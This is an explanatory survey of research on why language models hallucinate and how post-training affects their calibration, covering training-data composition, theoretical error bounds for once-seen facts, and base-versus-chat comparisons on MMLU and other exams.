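*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common each kind of web page is. It uses a small model to sort pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, by topic and format. The pages contain 200 billion tokens of cleaned text, and the figures below are percentages of those tokens.

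| Kind of page | Cleaned web text | Mixture tuned for MMLU | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| FAQ pages | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Transcripts of speech, including court hearings | 2.5 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 4.9 |
| Health (any format) | 6.5 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Crime and law (any format) | 3.1 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Finance and business (any format) | 7.5 | 3.3 | 5.9 |

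Forums and FAQ pages make up just over 1% of the cleaned text, but their share grows when developers select which pages to train on. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of pages and used the results to predict which mixture would make the correct answers most probable on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including professional medicine and law. That mixture has three times as much forum text and hardly any transcripts. The DCLM filter keeps pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Even before post-training, then, a base model trained on the filtered pages has learned partly from text that developers chose because it resembles a chatbot's replies.

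Even a small share of the web contains a great many examples. *MFAQ* (2021) describes 155 million question-answer pairs collected from 24 million pages in Common Crawl. The collection covers only pages with a tag that identifies them to search engines as FAQs.

Developers also add question-answer text written by other models. One large set, part of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC collection, has 499.5 billion tokens of such pairs. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that its model was trained on the set twice, which made it 4.3% of all training tokens. Mid-training mixes can contain a much larger share. In the mix Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, three sets of synthetic questions and answers made up 13.9% of the tokens, and two sets of instruction data made up another 6.1%. For the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 17 billion tokens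 of instruction data and 1.26 billion of curated Stack Exchange questions and answers in the mid-training pool. When a model writes questions from a document, the document normally contains the answers, so these sets probably include very few questions without an answer.

Some of this material looks just like an exam. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists data in the style of supervised fine-tuning as a regular part of NVIDIA's pretraining text. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes one NVIDIA dataset of multiple-choice questions with worked solutions, general MMLU-style questions, and question-answer pairs based on undergraduate and graduate texts. Developers have a good reason to include such data, since in a test reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adding synthetic questions modelled on public datasets raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9.

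It is harder to tell how much of this is medical or legal exam questions. Sets in the style of MMLU probably include some, since MMLU itself does. But the subjects listed for the Nemotron 3 Ultra questions, which range from science and mathematics to reading comprehension, do not include medicine or law.

The figures also omit how often a question in the text gets "I don't know" as its reply, which is the frequency that matters most for this argument. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) came close to testing the effect of format directly. It compared three versions of one model, whose training was continued on real web text, on synthetic questions and answers made from the same documents, or on a mixture. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was practically the same, at 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%. Also counting how often each version declined to answer would have shown whether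 the question-answer format itself discourages abstention.

### The "is it valid?" problem

The format of the text explains why a model would seldom abstain, but not why its answers would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues explain the errors by comparing writing valid text with recognising it. They show that a model that often fails to recognise valid text must also often write invalid text.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid if the date is right and an error if it is wrong. "I don't know Zdan's birthday" is also valid. The paper assumes that all the training text is valid, which is unrealistic in practice.

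Next they set a test. Half of its items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test if one accepts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of items this procedure labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $\text{err}$ for the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text. Then

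$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The factor of two comes from errors that the procedure accepts as valid. It accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, but each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. The model therefore generates each accepted error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

The other mistake is rejecting a valid text. Suppose the rejected texts make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model, in the sense used here, also produces low-probability texts about 30% of the time. Each of these texts has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and only $|V|$ texts are valid. The valid texts in this group therefore have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, and the rest of the 30% must be errors.

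The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and only two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own texts and real texts have a probability above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the two rates differed, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the cross-entropy loss. A small $\delta$ is a much weaker condition than a low ECE, since it concerns a single threshold. Even a model that knew nothing and gave every text the same probability would meet it.

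The theorem applies to base models, because the errors result from predicting text well. Other systems can avoid them. In an earlier version of the paper, Vempala and his co-authors point out that one could build a database of questions and answers, attach a calculator, and have it reply "I don't know" to everything else. This system would never make anything up, but it would predict text very badly. Later training could also remove the errors from a base model.

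### Facts that appear only once

For one kind of fact, Kalai and colleagues can estimate how often a model will confuse valid and invalid texts, which the general bound doesn't specify. They call these facts arbitrary, meaning that no pattern would let anyone work them out. Birthdays are an example, because knowing a million of them doesn't help with the next person's.

Suppose the training text contains $N$ examples of a question with a reply. Let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that get an answer exactly once in that text, divided by $N$. With at least 99% probability,

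$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The authors' example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million examples, the term for wrong answers takes off about 0.5 percentage points and the term containing $N$ about 1.5, which leaves 18%, less any miscalibration.

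The birthdays a model saw only once can be used to estimate how many it never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a collection concern people who appear nowhere else in it, about a fifth of further mentions will concern someone new. The model has no information about these people's birthdays, so it guesses a date and is nearly always wrong. It could have memorised the birthdays it saw once, so it doesn't necessarily get those wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

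As an invented legal example, suppose the training text states the first page of a reported court case a million times, and 300,000 of those statements (30%) are about cases whose page number appears nowhere else. If there are 1,000 possible page numbers, the formula subtracts 0.2 percentage points from that 30% for the number of possible wrong answers and 11.8 for the sample size. The model must then get at least 18% of such questions wrong, less any miscalibration, and the best estimate would be nearer 30%. With only 10,000 such statements, the deduction for sample size alone would be 90 points and the guarantee would be useless, although the reasoning behind it would still hold.

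This result would apply to rare drug interactions only if the question were open-ended, such as which of several hundred drugs a new medicine interacts with. "Do these two drugs interact?" has only one wrong answer, so the formula subtracts 200 percentage points and guarantees nothing. For an exam question with four options, it subtracts 67. The result therefore applies to names, dates and page numbers, but barely to the multiple-choice exams that researchers often use to measure confidence. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice, but it depends on how well the best model of a given type could tell right answers from wrong ones, not on how often facts appear in the training text.

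It is unclear whether professional facts are unusually rare in the training text. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) lists finance, law and science among the least represented fields in web crawls. Wettig and colleagues found that finance and business was the third-largest of 24 topics, but their category includes marketing and human resources. A field's share of the text is also only a rough guide to how rare its facts are, because a small field could repeat the same few facts many times.

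Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the once-seen result on models small enough for them to control every fact. They trained the models, which predict each word or item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, director, genre and year. As the share of once-seen records rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The once-seen share alone would suggest a rise twice as steep, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound allows miscalibration to offset some of the errors.

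They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, repeating some examples to make the models deliberately miscalibrated. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%. These results support a link between rare facts and errors, at least for short structured facts in small models. The trade-off between calibration and errors seems to depend on the model type and on when the repetition happens.

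### Why cleaner text and more "I don't know" would not be enough

The theorem applies to training text that contains no falsehoods, so removing every falsehood would not solve the problem. Cleaning the text would stop a model from copying other people's mistakes, but the model would still have to guess at facts missing from the text.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to stop a model from guessing. For example, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model in their proof that memorises every answer in its training text. On questions the text never answers, the model abstains as often as "I don't know" would appear in such text, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

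Suppose 10% of questions of every kind in the training text get the reply "I don't know". A model trained on this text is then asked 1,000 questions, 800 of which are answered somewhere in it. The model abstains on 100 questions, including 80 it could have answered correctly. It attempts 180 of the 200 it can't answer and gets nearly all of them wrong. About 20% of its 900 attempts are therefore wrong, the same share as if the text had never contained an "I don't know". The model has learned how often people abstain, but people write "I don't know" because of gaps in their own knowledge, which have no particular connection to what a model will fail to learn.

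Abstentions in the training text would help more if they were concentrated on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. If most entries for uncommon drug combinations in drug references read "no data available", a model could learn to write the same about other uncommon combinations, and it would make fewer errors there. But to add abstentions this way for every subject, developers would need to know which facts the model was going to miss, and they can only learn that by training it.

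### A calibrated model can still sound certain

A base model that has learned from guides with conflicting deadlines can be well calibrated and still state either deadline as plain fact, because it writes one token at a time. Legal text seldom hedges about deadlines, so the model writes "The deadline is" before choosing the number. If it gives "21 days" a probability of 60% and "30 days" 40%, about six in ten replies would say 21 days and the rest 30. The uncertainty would show in the token probabilities or across repeated replies, but a user who asks once sees only one unhedged sentence.

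Birthdays are a more extreme case. Vempala and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. Any one of these replies could pass for knowledge, but the model's inconsistency shows that it did not know the date. The researchers remark that a sentence expressing such low confidence would sound very odd, because nobody writes that they are 1/365 certain of a date.

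This accounts for guessing and plain wording, but not for a model that gives a wrong answer 95% probability, which the training objective discourages. Suppose a model's favoured answers to a set of two-option questions are right 60% of the time. If it gives them 60% probability, its average cross-entropy loss is 0.67 per question. If it gives them 95%, the loss rises to 1.23. Whether real base models are this well calibrated has to be measured, and many of them have already trained on instruction data.

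"Calibrated" also has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in most studies of confidence. Kalai and colleagues write that a model which has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, meaning that it no longer matches its training text because it abstains where the text would have given an answer. Such a model could still be right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. So a large $\delta$ after chat training would not by itself show that the model had become overconfident.

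### How much of professional work this covers

The once-seen result is a poor explanation for the missed court deadline that began this subject, because the 21-day limit must appear on thousands of pages. A model that says 30 days has probably mixed up federal and state rules, which is a failure to use the context. Kalai and Vempala (2023) say in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause made-up answers on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic ones such as arithmetic. Much professional work is of this kind. For example, a pharmacist adjusting a dose for a patient's weight follows a rule, and so does an accountant calculating depreciation.

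The general bound still covers such questions, because a model can be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones for many reasons. For example, the way it represents text may make the task hard, as when models count the letters in a word. But without an estimate of how often this happens in, say, tax law, the bound predicts only that there will be some errors.

The once-seen result does not easily explain made-up references, which models have been notorious for producing. Publications usually appear in many places, such as journal sites, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so Kalai and colleagues would expect few of them to be once-seen facts. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. The same may be true of well-known court cases, which judges and textbooks cite repeatedly. The once-seen result would better explain errors about obscure cases.

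Kalai and colleagues call their setting stylised, and its assumptions could make their estimate too high or too low. They assume that the answers to different questions are unrelated, but medical answers often are related. Drugs of the same class tend to share interactions, for example, so a model could work out some facts it never saw. They also assume that users ask about things as often as the text mentions them. But a lawyer may turn to a chatbot because a case is obscure, and the error rate on such questions would be higher than the formula suggests.

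The theorem also does not distinguish hedged answers from unhedged ones. It classifies every reply as correct, wrong or abstaining, so if the date is wrong, "3 July" and "I think it's 3 July, but please check" count as the same error. The argument that pretraining produces unhedged wording therefore depends entirely on models imitating the style of their source text.

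## Comparing a base model with its chat version

Training on text prediction should discourage a base model from giving high probability to wrong answers. The most direct test of this is to measure the same model before and after its developers turn it into an assistant. Both versions share their pretraining, so if the pretraining text made the model overconfident, the base model should already be overconfident. The evidence so far suggests the base model usually isn't, at least when researchers measure confidence by token probability or sampling agreement.

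### How to run the comparison

The comparison needs a base model and the chat model that its developers made from it. Meta, for example, published Llama 3.1 in both forms. Any difference between the two then comes from the training in between, which may have been one step or several.

The researcher puts the same questions to both models. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the prompt has to look like a document it can continue: a question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:", often after a few solved examples. The researcher can give the chat model the same document or wrap the question in the chat template, the fixed markup that labels which text is the user's and which is the assistant's.

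Researchers must also measure confidence the same way in both models. When they use token probabilities on a four-option multiple-choice exam, they usually divide each letter's probability by the sum of all four. If they compared a base model's token probabilities with a chat model's stated percentages, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the model or the measure.

The last steps are to plot the results and score them. A reliability diagram has confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point for each confidence band. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it. In the invented bar exam from earlier, the chat model's top band would be at 95% confidence and 68% accuracy. The scores should include accuracy as well as ECE and the Brier score, because a chat model that answers more questions correctly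 ought to be more confident. The plot is still needed because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of this kind. Using a subset of the MMLU exam, OpenAI plotted GPT-4's confidence in each of the four answer choices against how often that choice was right. The base model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, close to perfect. After post-training it was 0.074, about ten times as high.

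Even an ECE as low as 0.074 is close to the worst that a strong model can get through overconfidence under this scoring method. Suppose a model gives 100% to one of the four letters on every question and is right 85% of the time. For the letters it chooses, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points. The three letters it rejects on each question get a confidence of zero, but each is right 5% of the time, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075. GPT-4 may therefore have been almost certain of nearly every answer after post-training, though confirming this would require its accuracy on that subset.

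The same post-training that made GPT-4 less well calibrated also made its answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with popular but false answers. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained model did much better.

OpenAI did not release either version's weights, so outsiders could not repeat the test or look for the training step that made the later version worse. The plot for that version is labeled "ppo", a reinforcement-learning method common in RLHF. But developers normally do supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, so the label doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

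### Six open-weight pairs

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later used MMLU to test six pairs of models that anyone can download, each a base model and its chat version. The pairs covered a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Earlier studies had tested chat models only in the chat format, which might itself have inflated their confidence, since chat models often open a reply with "Certainly" or "Sure". To separate the effect of the training from that of the format, the researchers tested each chat version twice, first with the same plain document prompt as its base model and then with the chat template. The table gives their results for three of the pairs.

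| Model | Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 62.8 | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| | Chat, no template | 68.8 | 0.118 | 0.189 |
| | Chat, with template | 69.1 | 0.167 | 0.201 |
| Qwen3 4B | Base | 67.7 | 0.043 | 0.171 |
| | Chat, no template | 69.8 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| | Chat, with template | 73.0 | 0.242 | 0.246 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 49.5 | 0.062 | 0.197 |
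| | Chat, no template | 57.0 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| | Chat, with template | 58.1 | 0.421 | 0.416 |

Across all six pairs, post-training more than tripled average ECE, from 0.062 to 0.193, and the template added another 0.027. The paper gives these increases as 13.1% and 2.74%, which are absolute differences on ECE's scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with the training and 1.1 with the template, so the models' confidence must have risen by much more than that.

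Individual models varied widely around these averages. Post-training raised ECE by 0.32 in Gemma 3 4B but by only 0.02 in Llama 3.1 70B. In the two Llama models, the template raised ECE about as much as post-training did (0.049 against 0.051 in the 8B model, and 0.029 against 0.022 in the 70B model). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause of miscalibration, which is true of the Qwen and Gemma models but hardly of Llama. Some of the template's effect may come from the instruction, which changed from "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)" to "Answer the following multiple-choice question".

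Gemma 3 4B's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for the method the paper describes, which scores all four options, as OpenAI did. Under that method, a model that is right 58% of the time can't score above 0.32. The numbers make sense if they cover only the letter the model chose. In that case, Gemma's ECE of 0.421 means that it gave nearly every answer a probability close to 100% while getting 42% of them wrong.

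The test also seems to have used only 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, because fifteen of the eighteen accuracy figures in the full results are multiples of 1/285 after rounding. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.05 by chance, which is most of what the base models scored. This makes the template's effect on any single model hard to distinguish from noise, although the rise in ECE across all six models is more convincing.

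### Answers labelled as the model's own

The chat template also lets researchers show a model the same answer as either its own words or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this to test whether authorship affects confidence. They gave each chat model a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for every option, including those the model would not have chosen.

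On average, all six models were more confident in answers labelled as their own. The difference was 0.158 by P(True), the probability of the token "true" when the model judges an answer, 0.181 for stated percentages, and 0.268 for labels from "very low" to "very high". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would instead have favoured the user's answers. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-5.2, where the differences ranged from 0.08 to 0.22. They also found it on mathematics problems and questions without answer options.

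Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them would add up to 100%. The average total was between about 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the user's, and between about 198% and 315% when they were presented as the model's own.

The two prompts for stated percentages differ in wording as well as in the label. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which may account for part of the difference in the percentages. Ownership bias also can't explain the rise in token probability on MMLU, because the model had not yet given an answer in that test. Most of that rise occurred without the template, where no text was marked as the model's. Ownership bias is better understood as a second source of overconfidence, which arises when chat models assess their own replies. A simple fix may be to show the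 model its answer as if the user had written it.

### Three more pairs, and how they word their explanations

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, asked whether models that become more confident also become more repetitive. They compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and two easier exams, ARC-Easy (school science) and CommonsenseQA. Besides ECE they measured entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its probability over the $M$ options:

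$$H = -\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j}{\log M}.$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely.

For each question, they also had the model write five explanations of its answer, and measured how many word sequences the explanations shared using a score called Self-BLEU. The last column below is 1 minus that score, so a lower figure means the explanations were more alike. Each cell lists the base model first and the chat model second.

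| Pair, on MMLU | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | ECE | Variety between explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8 → 71.7 | 0.43 → 0.13 | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.67 → 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 → 59.7 | 0.68 → 0.33 | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.80 → 0.72 |

Entropy fell and ECE rose for every model on every exam. Qwen2.5 on MMLU is the clearest case, because the chat model was about as accurate as the base model but concentrated its probability much more heavily on one option. The drop in entropy is roughly what would result from raising one option's probability from 85% to 97%, with the rest split evenly among the others.

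Llama 3.1 8B was also among the six models Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. They found an ECE of 0.066 for the base version, while Proskurina and colleagues found 0.005. The gap fits the suspicion that much of the 0.066 was noise from a short exam, though differences between the two teams' prompts may also have contributed.

The explanations became more alike in all nine comparisons. This held on CommonsenseQA even when Proskurina and colleagues kept only questions on which both versions chose the same answer and cut the explanations to equal length. But under the same controls, the share of distinct word pairs rose by about 0.05 in Mistral and Llama and stayed the same in Qwen. Chat training seems to have made the models explain an answer in similar words each time, without making each explanation more repetitive.

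The result suggests that asking a chat model the same question again is a weak way to check its answer. If the model explains a diagnosis five times in nearly the same words, the later explanations add little to the first. However, the measure does not show whether the model hedges, since five explanations that all began "I'm fairly sure" would count as very similar, and so would five that all stated the diagnosis as fact.

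Stated confidence also rose in all nine comparisons, but this often brought it closer to the models' actual accuracy, because the base models had stated less confidence than their accuracy warranted. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the base version of Qwen2.5 stated an average confidence of 27% but got 85% of the answers right.

### Why text prediction should calibrate meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should often make a model's confidence in the meaning of its replies match its accuracy. This isn't obvious, because pretraining scores a model only on the next token. In a multiple-choice exam, one token contains the whole answer, but outside exams a model can phrase the same answer in hundreds of ways.

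Confidence here means how often the model's 50 replies to a question agree. Replies with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", count as the same answer. The model gets a question right if its most common answer is correct.

Suppose that, on some set of questions, a base model is 70% confident by this measure but right only 60% of the time. A simple adjustment would improve its predictions. Whenever it is 70% confident, it should make every phrasing of its favourite answer a little less likely and every other reply a little more likely. If $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of reply $z$ to question $x$, and $c$ is the model's confidence on that question, the adjusted model is

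$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ gives the favourite answer} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the function $\tau$ sets the size of the adjustment at each level of confidence. In this example, $\tau(0.7) = -0.44$ brings the model's confidence down from 70% to 60% and reduces its cross-entropy loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this form would reduce its loss.

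The paper then assumes that pretraining makes all the easy improvements of this kind. This is plausible, because if a small change to the model would have reduced the loss, training should have found it. The paper cites earlier theory that supports a weaker version of this assumption.

Whether the adjustment is easy depends on how well the model can predict its own answers. It writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it has to start adjusting at the first token, which may only be "The". It can do this without determining whether Paris is right, if it can estimate from the question alone how often it would answer Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates at each point in its reply could make the adjustment with little extra computation, but not that a model would learn to do this in training.

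The argument also requires the test questions to resemble the pretraining text, in their answers as well as their subjects. It therefore doesn't imply that a base model will be calibrated on TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is false. Nakkiran and colleagues mention this as a case where miscalibration would be consistent with their theory. A model could still inherit inflated probabilities from the pretraining text, at least where the text repeats a falsehood very often, such as a popular myth about antibiotics.

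### Testing the theory on real models

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from this argument:

1. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
2. Reinforcement learning and DPO may break calibration, because the argument applies only to models trained on next-token loss.
3. Step-by-step reasoning may break it even in base models, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before working through it.

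The study included more than 650 experiments on base and chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two sets of questions tested factual knowledge (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two tested mathematics (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2). Each prompt began with five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a few words, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after reasoning step by step.

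Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the largest, so a model does not have to know many answers for its agreement to match its accuracy. The result held even on SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, and they were usually overconfident. But chat models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

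Base models that reasoned step by step on the mathematics questions were underconfident too. Suppose a model works through the same problem 50 times and gets 42 in 30 attempts and various wrong answers in the other 20. Its confidence, measured by how often its answers agree, is 60%. But if its most common answer to problems like this is almost always right, its accuracy is near 100%. The same models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the reasoning, rather than the subject, must have caused the mismatch.

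Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition behind the theory. They trained a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, which final answers the model would give and how often. Where the add-on predicted well, the base model was also well calibrated. It predicted worst for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and calibration was poor there too. This is a correlation across 15 cases on one set of questions. Because the test doesn't require an answer key, a hospital could in principle use it to judge whether a base model is likely to be calibrated on the hospital's dosage questions before anyone has worked out the right doses.

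Image classifiers are an apparent counterexample, because they learn from a similar loss but are sometimes badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when developers stop training. People who train classifiers often continue after the loss on new images has begun to rise, because they care about accuracy, whereas language-model developers watch the loss itself and stop before it rises. By the same reasoning, a base model that saw one collection of exam questions too many times during mid-training might become overconfident on similar questions while remaining well calibrated elsewhere.

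### Which step raises the confidence

In all these comparisons, most of the excess probability appeared after the base model was complete. This is strong evidence against the version of the inherited account in which models absorb inflated probabilities from pretraining text. It also makes mid-training an unlikely cause, to the extent that these base models had already trained on questions and answers. But both the post-training account and the mixed one fit this result.

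These comparisons also don't rule out that models inherit confident wording and guessing from pretraining text. None of the researchers counted hedges or boosters in the replies. MMLU accepts only a letter as an answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues showed their models five questions with answers before asking another, which gives the models little encouragement to say "I don't know".

Comparing a base model with its chat version also doesn't show which step of post-training made calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral 7B with two versions of it, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, since only the DPO step uses a loss other than next-token loss.

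*Know When You're Wrong* bases its distinction between imitation and reward on a similar split in Qwen3 4B, a chat model that was trained further in different ways on the same data. Both reinforcement learning and DPO made the model's calibration worse. In the DPO pairs, the preferred answers were the correct labels, and the rejected ones were random wrong options or, for mathematics and trivia, blank. Raters' preference for a confident tone played no part in these pairs, so DPO can apparently harm calibration without it.

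In contrast, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly, and that RLHF afterwards did little further harm, even over three passes through the data. The instruction-tuned model had been trained for three passes over Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that another model wrote. Next-token training calibrates a model to its training text, so repeated passes over a narrow, artificial set could make its probabilities less accurate on exam questions. If so, whether supervised fine-tuning harms calibration depends on the examples it uses.

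## What can mislead the comparison

In most of these tests, base models appear well calibrated and chat models appear overconfident. But post-training is rarely the only difference between the two measurements. For example, researchers often prompt the two models differently, and the chat model usually gets more questions right. Some of these differences could produce the calibration gap by themselves, while others make a real effect of post-training look smaller.

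### Prompts that favour one model

Many comparisons give the base model a few solved examples but give the chat model only the question. The examples can themselves improve calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's base models were better calibrated on a large collection of multiple-choice tasks with five examples than with none. A researcher who gave examples only to the base model would therefore attribute to post-training a difference that the examples partly caused.

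*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used unequal prompts of this kind, with three examples for base models and none for chat models, but included a partial check. Both models wrote lists of 20 draws from a given distribution. The base model's lists were reasonably close on all five tasks, so it must have been able to follow the request. A fuller check would test each model with both prompts, which takes four measurements instead of two. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did most of this by testing chat models with the base model's prompt. ECE still tripled, so unequal prompts can't explain most of that result.

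The prompt affects measured confidence much more when models answer in their own words than when they choose from lettered options. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five chat models had already given to four sets of questions and measured the token probability of those answers after different prompts. After the bare question, the probability averaged 15% and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability, it averaged 73% and was above accuracy in all 20. The same models could therefore appear underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt, even though their answers were the same. With lettered options, changing the prompt altered ECE by 0.057 or less in four of the five models.

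### Letters and "Sure"

Lettered options cause a different problem, because chat models often begin with a pleasantry. Suppose a chat model has a 97% chance of starting its reply with "Sure", a 2.4% chance of starting with "B" and a 0.2% chance of starting with each of the other three letters. Dividing by the total for the four letters raises the figure for "B" to 80%. But that 80% describes only the 3% of replies that would start with a letter, and the model might favour another answer after "Sure".

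The warning sign is a low total probability for the four answer letters before their probabilities are divided by that total. Researchers can easily report this figure. They can also avoid the problem by starting the assistant's turn with "Answer:", as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, or by letting the model write its reply and then looking for the letter, as Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh did in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2025). In an earlier version of that study, they failed to find an answer in only 0.3% of nearly 600,000 replies, and most of those failures came from weaker models.

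Lettered answer options may also make base models look better calibrated than they are. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", their models became less accurate and less well calibrated. Even the largest, with 52 billion parameters, chose that option too rarely, and showing it 20 examples did not help. A base model can apparently compare four diagnoses much better than it can judge whether any of them is right.

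### Accuracy changes as well

ECE depends on accuracy as much as on confidence. If post-training raised a model's average confidence from 70% to 90% and its accuracy from 60% to 80%, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 10 points before and after, and wouldn't reflect the rise in confidence. Easy exams also limit how much overconfidence can be measured, since a model that is right 95% of the time can't be overconfident by more than five points on average.

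The marking scheme can change how well calibrated a model looks. When Kim and Kang required answers to match the answer key exactly, accuracy fell by about 11 points, although the answers and the confidence were unchanged. This made the models' stated confidence look worse, because it had already been too high, but made their token probabilities after the bare question look better, because most of those had been too low.

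A change in accuracy between the base and chat models can distort the comparison. Reporting average confidence and accuracy separately helps, as does looking for pairs whose accuracy barely changed. Qwen2.5 7B is one such pair, and its ECE on MMLU still rose sharply. In most of the other pairs accuracy went up, which by itself would have made the chat model look less overconfident, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

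### When the model states its own confidence

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models for their best guess and the probability that it was right. They compared this stated probability with how often ten replies to the same question agreed. In a variation, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable one. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

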